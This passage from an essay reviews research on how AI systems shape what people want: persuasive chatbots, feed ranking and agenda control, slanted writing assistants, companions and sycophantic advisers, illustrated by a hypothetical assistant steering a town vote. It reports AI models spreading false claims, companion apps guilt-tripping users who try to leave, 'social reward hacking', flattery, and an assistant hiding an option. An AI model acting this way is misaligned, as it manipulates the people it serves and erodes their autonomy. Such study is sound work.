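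Lin and colleagues come closest, in a side experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, those who heard the case for the proposal ended up 16 points more favourable to legalising psychedelics than those who heard the case against. They were also 9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but the two groups' views on cannabis didn't differ significantly. Persuasion on one question therefore spread to a broader attitude, though people may only have learned something about drugs.

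These actions are weaker evidence of what people want than they seem. In the petition experiments, the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Lin and colleagues found something similar with turnout. The pro-Harris model raised her supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points but had no significant effect on that of Trump's supporters. An assistant could therefore win the town vote for the park by getting the park's supporters to the polls, without changing anyone's preference about the site.

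### Facts, pressure and personal details

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

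Other experiments also suggest that information helps AI persuade people. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 10.6 points when they told models to use facts and evidence, and 8.3 points when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. When Lin and colleagues told models to avoid facts, the gap between the two groups fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland.

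Persuasion is supposed to work by putting considerations to people, but the considerations don't have to be true to persuade them. In the debater study, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. In the 2025 study, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. The inaccuracy may be a by-product and not the cause of the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

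Researchers also don't know why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the overall effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. This last possibility is much closer to manipulation than the first two, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the three.

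Pressure has worked somewhat better for changing actions. In the second petition experiment, models used one of eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was the least effective, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7. These differences are modest, and the model in the donation experiment had a large effect when instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

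The gains from personalisation, in which a persuader fits its case to what it knows about someone, seem small so far, though many people expect it to be the main danger. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that campaigns have always had to spend effort profiling people and writing to each of them, and that language models could do both with little effort. In the 2025 study, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point with any method. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, removing personalisation made no significant difference.

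These results apply to profiles that contain little information about a person. The richest profiles in the 2025 study contained a person's starting opinion, their explanation of it and nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant that has talked to the widower every night since his wife died knows far more about him, and these experiments don't show what it could do with that knowledge.

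### Whether a persuader could produce any view it chose

An experiment that pushes everyone in one direction can't test for control over the will, but a few experiments have pushed people in both directions. Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and found it about equally good at raising and lowering belief in a conspiracy theory. People started at around 55 on the 100-point scale and finished, on average, in the high 60s or the low 40s. Most ended up more or less unsure, and only 7% of those who heard the case for the theory moved 40 points or more towards it.

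In the psychedelics experiment, the effect of persuasion depended heavily on people's prior views. Among the 193 people without strong views, those who heard the case for voting yes finished 22.7 points more likely to support the measure than those who heard the case for voting no, one of the largest two-way effects in this literature. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards yes but remained on the "no" side on average, and strong supporters moved only 5.6 points away from yes. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) summarises decades of psychological research that found the same pattern, in which weakly held attitudes shift easily but beliefs tied to identity or morals resist change. Firm opinions of Trump and Harris might also explain why the American effect was so much smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones, though the experiments didn't test this.

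The debater study's results were more striking among people who initially opposed a policy. After talking to the AI for a quarter of an hour, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. That is a lot of influence for such a short conversation, though about half of the opponents who talked to the AI were not persuaded.

Control also depends on the range of options people can be persuaded to accept, and the experiments tested options that people were fairly likely to accept. For its first ten issues, the 2025 study used policies with moderate public support, so that opinions could move either way. In the other study, debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best. Both choices make sense for measuring persuasion, but they leave out views that almost nobody would accept. A model that can raise support for a plausible housing policy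 by 14 points might not raise support at all for a proposal to demolish the town hospital.

People can also change back when they hear a correction. After the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and corrected its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is good evidence that the new beliefs were not fixed, although the correction was immediate and thorough, and few people get one like it outside an experiment. Suspicion also makes people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

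Some limits on AI persuasion come from the model rather than the audience. Standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points, but by only 4.6 when the researchers told it to use accurate arguments. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. These limits protect people only while the model's operator keeps them in place, and they wouldn't stop a model from making an accurate but one-sided case for a park.

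On this evidence, one conversation gives a persuader strong influence over a person's view, but not control. An election has only a few possible results, so a small shift can decide it. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to the pro-Trump model, and 2.2 points less likely to say they would vote for him. Her lead was therefore about 5.3 points larger in the first group. If a single company could put every voter through such a conversation just before polling day, with nobody arguing back, and its model was equally persuasive in both directions, it could choose the winner of any election that would otherwise finish within about 2.6 points. With the Canadian figures, the range is about 9 points.

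In a close election, the company would control the majority's will without controlling any particular voter's, but it would not have this power in a landslide. So in the town, the assistant's ability to produce a majority for either plan might depend less on how persuasive it is than on how evenly the residents were already divided.

### Survey settings, attention and fading

It is hard to get every voter to have a conversation with a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and that experiments skip the first step by paying participants for their attention. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74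 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns could expand their usual methods much more easily.

The finding that chatbots are only as persuasive as videos may already be out of date. Chen and colleagues told Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to listen, build rapport and show compassion, which resembles approaches that Hackenburg and colleagues found less effective than giving facts. The point about attention has held up better. In the 2025 study, people stayed for an average of seven exchanges when they could have left after two, so they found the conversations at least tolerable, but they had signed up to take surveys for money. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them, which might have made them more guarded or more willing to play along.

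People already use AI assistants for everyday questions such as what to cook, so these assistants don't have to find an audience the way a campaign chatbot does. Chen and colleagues expect the risk from AI persuasion to grow as more people use chatbots. But none of these experiments shows what happens when a model inserts a political argument into a conversation about something else. Users might not notice it, or they might be annoyed enough to stop using the assistant.

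The other reason for doubt is that the effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave people from the donation experiment another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people donated.

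A lasting effect of 1.9 points from one short conversation is more than most persuaders achieve, but it hardly amounts to a new set of wants. Whether the fading protects people depends on the persuader's goal. A persuader trying to win a vote needs a majority only on the day, so an effect that lasts a week is enough. To change what residents care about permanently, it would probably have to keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. They also note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages from someone a person already knows can be unusually effective.

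## Evidence on AI selection and ranking of what people see

An AI system can affect what people choose by selecting what they see, without arguing for anything. Social media algorithms do this when they rank posts. The selection may change a person's tastes, as when a resident whose feed is full of families enjoying parks comes to like parks more. Or the feed may leave her tastes alone but keep an option out of her sight, which is called agenda control.

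### Options that people never hear of

Suppose the town's site has room for a small park with a few flats beside it, and the council would build this mixed plan if a majority asked for it. If the town's 100 voters compared all three plans, they would rank them like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Park | Mixed plan | Flats |
| 35 | Flats | Mixed plan | Park |
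| 25 | Mixed plan | Park | Flats |

The mixed plan would beat the park by 60 votes to 40 and the flats by 65 to 35. But when residents ask the assistant for ideas, it mentions only the park and the flats, and nobody thinks of combining them. The park wins by 65 votes to 35. The assistant hasn't said anything false or changed how anyone would rank the three plans. Setting the order of the votes wouldn't have produced this result, because the mixed plan would beat either rival whenever it came up.

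This case raises a difficulty for Ingham's definition of control. By that definition, the residents control the choice among all three plans, because the council would build the mixed plan if they collectively wanted it. But they won't come to want a plan they have never heard of. They are worse off than Ingham's indifferent autocrat, who could form a view whenever he liked.

One could reply that if a preference is only a disposition, 60 of the residents already prefer the mixed plan to the park, whether or not they have ever thought about it. The council then fails the test because it builds something else. But this reading makes the council responsible for wants that nobody has expressed, and it fits badly with Ingham's examples, in which people would form views and officials would hear about them.

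Another reply tightens Ingham's condition that whoever has control must be capable of having a will. The residents can form opinions, but they can't currently form one about the mixed plan. If control required them to be capable of wanting each option, they would control only the choice between the park and the flats. But there are always options nobody has thought of, and a town hasn't lost control just because an architect will have a better idea next year. The stricter condition would need to pick out the options residents would have come across without the assistant.

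Agenda control is at least easier to reverse than a change in what people want. An inspector could show residents the mixed plan, and 60 of them would then prefer it to the park. If the assistant had instead made them dislike living near flats, showing them the plan wouldn't be enough.

It is also weaker than control over the will. The assistant can choose between the park and the mixed plan by hiding or revealing the mixed plan. It can't get the flats built unless it hides both alternatives, because the flats lose to either one.

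### RAND's account of agenda control

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists agenda control as one of three ways AI could reduce people's power to make decisions together. The others are disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans have decision-making roles, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that decide. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview about the report, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three. The AI doesn't vote, and people don't know about the options it leaves out.

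The report uses social choice theory to track who has the power to decide. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. It is minimal if losing any member would take away that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

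These measures would readily detect an AI system that took over the council's votes, but they might not detect that the assistant had hidden a plan. Any 51 of the town's 100 voters form a minimal decisive coalition, and they are all human whether the assistant mentions two plans or three. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing when AI systems shape which alternatives reach human decision-makers, and the town would need such a test.

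Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. This has a similar weakness, since residents can't reject the assistant's plan for one they don't know exists. He writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. This protects the options he could have thought of himself.

### Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

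Agenda control is hard to observe, so most of the evidence about selection comes from experiments that change people's feeds and then ask about their attitudes. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known ones during the 2020 US election. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes three experiments on consenting users, each lasting three months.

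In an experiment reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced participants' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Participants then spent much less time on both platforms. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a New York University research centre, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook and 22.1% on Instagram. Uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%. Even so, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization on the issues, or affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party.

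The other two experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the effects of showing people less from sources that shared their politics. The third experiment removed most reshared posts. People saw much less political news and knew less about the news as a result, but *The 2020 election on Facebook* (CITAP) reports no significant effect on polarization or individual political attitudes.

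The loss of news knowledge matters for agenda control because someone who misses a story about a new housing scheme can't ask for the scheme, even though her opinions haven't changed. In a separate experiment that took people off the platforms altogether, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) found that leaving Facebook also reduced knowledge of general news. Surveys that measure only attitudes would not detect this kind of effect.

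### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. In the summer of 2024, they recruited American users of X, formerly Twitter, and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

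The 1,256 people who finished the study took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added them higher up for others. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to three or more years of the long-term trend in American politics. The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be nearly zero or almost twice the estimate. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through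 the feed with fewer hostile posts, but the difference had disappeared by the post-experiment survey.

Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they could hardly have guarded against this influence. It also didn't significantly change how long they spent on X or how often they reposted or liked posts. A platform might therefore be able to show people fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement, though a larger study could still find a small drop.

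Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. People could still find the hostile posts if they kept scrolling, but those whose feeds moved these posts down saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Most people will never see something that an algorithm puts far enough down a list, so ranking can amount to agenda control even when every option remains available.

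### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues designed their own ranking, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied the one X used. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

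About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the rest the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
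| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, and these effects were all statistically significant. Switching it off didn't move their views back, and none of its effects was significant. The policy result is the closest to a change in wants, since people ranked issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by the priority they should have. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

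The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed users about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed did. It also showed them 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would then have taken up more of their chronological feeds too, so switching the algorithm off again wouldn't have removed them.

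This also affects how to interpret the Facebook and Instagram results. Most users there had used an algorithmic feed for years, and the experiment only switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that it may have found no political effect because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to earlier. Even a chronological feed may therefore reflect an algorithm's earlier influence on what someone chose to see.

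Another possible explanation for the difference is that people who had actively chosen the chronological feed were unusual, for example in wanting more control over what they saw, and reacted differently to the same posts. The results held up when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

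The study is also far from showing that X could make its users want anything it chose. The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm pushed in only one political direction.

### Writing assistants with a slant

A writing assistant selects ideas at a more sensitive moment, while someone is working out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected the opinions in people's posts, as judged by 500 independent readers. It also shifted the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

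AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing doesn't feel like persuasion because people think they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. The team repeated the experiment on a different topic and again found that the assistant swayed people. When the article was published, they were still investigating how long the effect lasted.

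*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this influence works. People who write alone search their memories for ideas. With an AI assistant, they spend more of their effort judging and developing the ideas it gives them, which the paper calls "reactive writing". This could lead to either kind of influence. A writer who spends ten minutes elaborating the case for a park may persuade herself of it. She may also never think of the mixed plan she would have come up with on her own.

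To test the second possibility directly, researchers could ask people to list the options for something like the town's site, with and without an assistant, then show everyone the options they had missed and count how many preferred one of them. The experiments on feeds and slanted assistants measured changes in attitudes, so they can't show how often this happens.

Writing assistants can also change how people's wishes appear to whoever is supposed to carry them out. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI help changes readers' impressions of a writer's views, and notes that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text. If the council relied on letters instead of a ballot, an assistant that made every letter sound keener on parks could change the decision without changing what any resident wanted. Ingham's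 test would detect this, because the council would no longer do what the residents wanted.

### From weeks to years

An experiment that finds no effect after three months can't rule out a slow one. Piccardi and colleagues' comparison with the long-term trend implies that Americans' feelings towards the other party have been cooling by about 0.7 degrees a year. If feed algorithms caused all of this at a steady rate, their effect would be 14 degrees over twenty years but less than 0.2 degrees over three months, which is far too small for an experiment of that size to detect.

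Some attitudes may also take longer to change than others. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this is why the X experiment shifted opinions on current issues but not party loyalty.

Experiments on individual users are also limited because everyone else's feed stays the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking algorithms may also change what people post, by rewarding some kinds of content over others. Users who switch to a chronological feed still read posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. Comparing users who switched with users who kept the algorithm would miss any effect common to both groups.

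It isn't safe to assume that small effects keep adding up. If every week of hostile posts had the same effect as the first, people's feelings towards the other party would fall by about 129 degrees in a year on a 100-degree scale. The effect must level off or fade at some point, and a one-week experiment can't show when.

The null results are also good evidence against the claim that feeds can quickly give people whatever political views a platform chooses. If they could, three months of very different content should have left some trace in the attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured. The results also count against the hope that switching off the algorithm would soon make people less polarized. A platform that wanted to control what its users want would probably need years, during which it would have to compete with everything else that influences them.

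## Evidence on AI companions and long-term advisers

The effects of one persuasive conversation mostly fade within months, but an AI companion can return to the same subject every evening. The widower who talks to the town's assistant each night gives it hundreds of chances to affect what he wants. Unlike most people in a ten-minute experiment, he also has feelings about the assistant itself.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) lists three features that distinguish a relationship from a series of separate exchanges. Each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. Only the user has to perceive these features, so it doesn't matter whether the AI feels anything.

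Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an AI system serve a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the system change each other. In a close relationship, the system can affect both a person's preferences and the feedback they give it. The paper warns of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape someone's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise its score but harm their long-term wellbeing. Here the influence incentive works through the relationship.

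### What a relationship adds to a message

A companion can build trust, and people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. It can also learn about the person. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects by having 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for some people, a questionnaire-based profile for others, and neither for the rest. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. The widower might therefore grow closer even to an assistant that remembered nothing about him.

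The assistant's approval can also become a reward. According to Kirk and colleagues, the brain responds to being liked or understood much as it does to material rewards. If the assistant is warmer when the widower talks about parks, he may talk about them more, even if it never argues for one. If he finds the assistant easier to talk to than his friends, he may consult them less and hear fewer objections to what it tells him.

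### Wanting companionship more while enjoying it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a relationship with an AI can change what a person wants. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user, while the coldest were formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some people discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed UK policy.

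In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm models. At the end, people who had used a warm model wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more than those who had used a cold one. Discussing emotional topics rather than policy raised this desire by 7.5 points. In a separate trial where people had only one conversation, neither difference was significant a month later.

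So repeated use increased people's desire for the product itself, much as Galbraith thought producing goods could create the wants those goods satisfy. This doesn't show that a companion could make someone want something else, such as a park. The change was also modest, and it was in what people said they would seek, not in what they later did.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they came to want the AI more while liking it less. Warmth caused only part of this, since the figure includes people who used cold models. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When a warm model was combined with emotional topics, there was about one additional case for every 11 people. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects on attachment, and they estimate that the typical model released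 in 2025 was only slightly cooler than these.

Some companion apps also pressure people who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to play the user in short chats on six apps and say goodbye. The study collected 1,200 replies and identified six manipulative tactics, including suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye. These simulated chats can't show how real people respond. However, an app could use all these tactics and still meet Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, as long as it closed when told to.

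### Loneliness and wellbeing

A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of those had used general-purpose assistants. Some users say that companions have eased their loneliness or helped them through suicidal thoughts. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on testing how chatbots respond to attachment, cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites studies that link companions with greater loneliness.

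The longer trials are less encouraging, but they don't show general harm. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused both changes.

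People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their initial loneliness and dependence. But people chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. The study randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different types of conversation. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

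Kirk and colleagues found that warm models improved people's mood just after a conversation but made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed policy. The policy conversations may have helped, since people who had them also ended up better off than people who talked to the AI only once, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise that comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller 21-day trial comparing an AI companion with word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

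Four weeks may be too short for friendships to weaken. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys of Character.AI users, taken about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. However, only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and participants had chosen for themselves whether to use a companion.

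### Advisers that agree too much

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than it should. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on personal conflicts. People who had talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship than people who had talked to a less sycophantic one. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict and their point of view less often.

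In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no AI conversations. By the end, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives than people with the neutral model (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people, so the model hadn't replaced their friends, at least within three weeks.

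People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model, even though it erased its record of each conversation. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of model, unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model tended to praise its objectivity.

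A sycophantic adviser follows a person's views instead of leading them, so sycophancy doesn't give the adviser control over what the person wants. But sycophancy may stop those wants from changing. A resident whose adviser tells her every evening that she is right about the park has less reason to listen to a neighbour who disagrees.

However, advice from current models doesn't always entrench people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, but participants didn't prefer greater sycophancy. People may want different things from an adviser when making an economic choice than when upset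 with a friend.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that people had started for their own reasons, not because an experiment required them to. The research came partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and covered about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

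Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less consistent with those values. In one of their examples, which is much like the town's case, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead them about what lives there, press them into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their view.

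A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. A severe rating for beliefs might mean that Claude had confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, it meant that the user systematically relied on Claude to decide what was right, and for actions, that they had handed over many decisions in different parts of their life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

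| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would imply about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

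The researchers also looked for conditions that might make distortion more likely. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as an extreme kind of authority in 1 in 3,900. Conversations with these features had more potential for distortion and more signs that it had happened.

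Claude rarely seems to have imposed a view on an unwilling user. People asked it whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and usually accepted the answer. The most common problem with beliefs was that Claude validated what the user already thought, and with actions, that it wrote complete messages that people appeared to send unchanged. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency. This is different from having someone change your mind, but a person who always asks Claude what to say to his sister may eventually stop working out what he wants to say.

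Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. In about 1 in 5,600, someone seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed distortion of value judgements in this sample, but their method would easily miss it because they examined each conversation separately, and people who had not noticed a change in their values would not report one.

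### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions each got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Such conversations also became more common over the period, though the people giving feedback may have changed.

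Self-ratifying control would produce ratings like these. If the assistant had persuaded a resident to care less about cheap rents, she would judge the conversation by her new priorities and conclude that it went well.

When there were signs of actual distortion, people who had adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, but people whose value judgements or actions seemed distorted gave ratings well below average. This fits the idea that people object only if they keep a standard the AI hasn't changed. However, the researchers often identified distorted actions from expressions of regret, and false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Regretful users would probably give worse ratings than grateful ones, whether or not the AI had changed their standards.

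The high ratings also have more innocent explanations. People may reasonably want to defer to an adviser, as they do to a doctor, and be glad of a clear answer. Claude may have given them good advice. They may also have enjoyed hearing that they were right, in which case Claude flattered a view they already held rather than producing a new one. The topic probably doesn't explain the ratings, because the pattern was similar across topics. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that helped them work out their own priorities. The study's scale treats that kind of help as having no potential for distortion, so the scale doesn't show how often users came away clearer about what they wanted.

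High ratings also don't guarantee that training will make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training assistants to predict which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing replies this way didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

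## Philosophical tests of whether a preference is a person's own

Even with a complete record of someone's life, far more than Sharma and colleagues had, researchers couldn't tell whether her wants were her own without criteria for judging them. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly in work on autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which generally concerns whether people can act on their desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Ingham's definition of control is closer to freedom, because it covers what the council would do with the residents' wants but not where those wants came from.

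Three residents who used to want the flats and now want the park can serve as test cases. None of them has heard anything false.

- Ruth talked to the assistant for an afternoon. It pointed out that many older people on her street live alone and have nowhere nearby to sit and talk. She checked this with her neighbours, thought about it for a week, and decided that she cared about their company more than about cheap rents.
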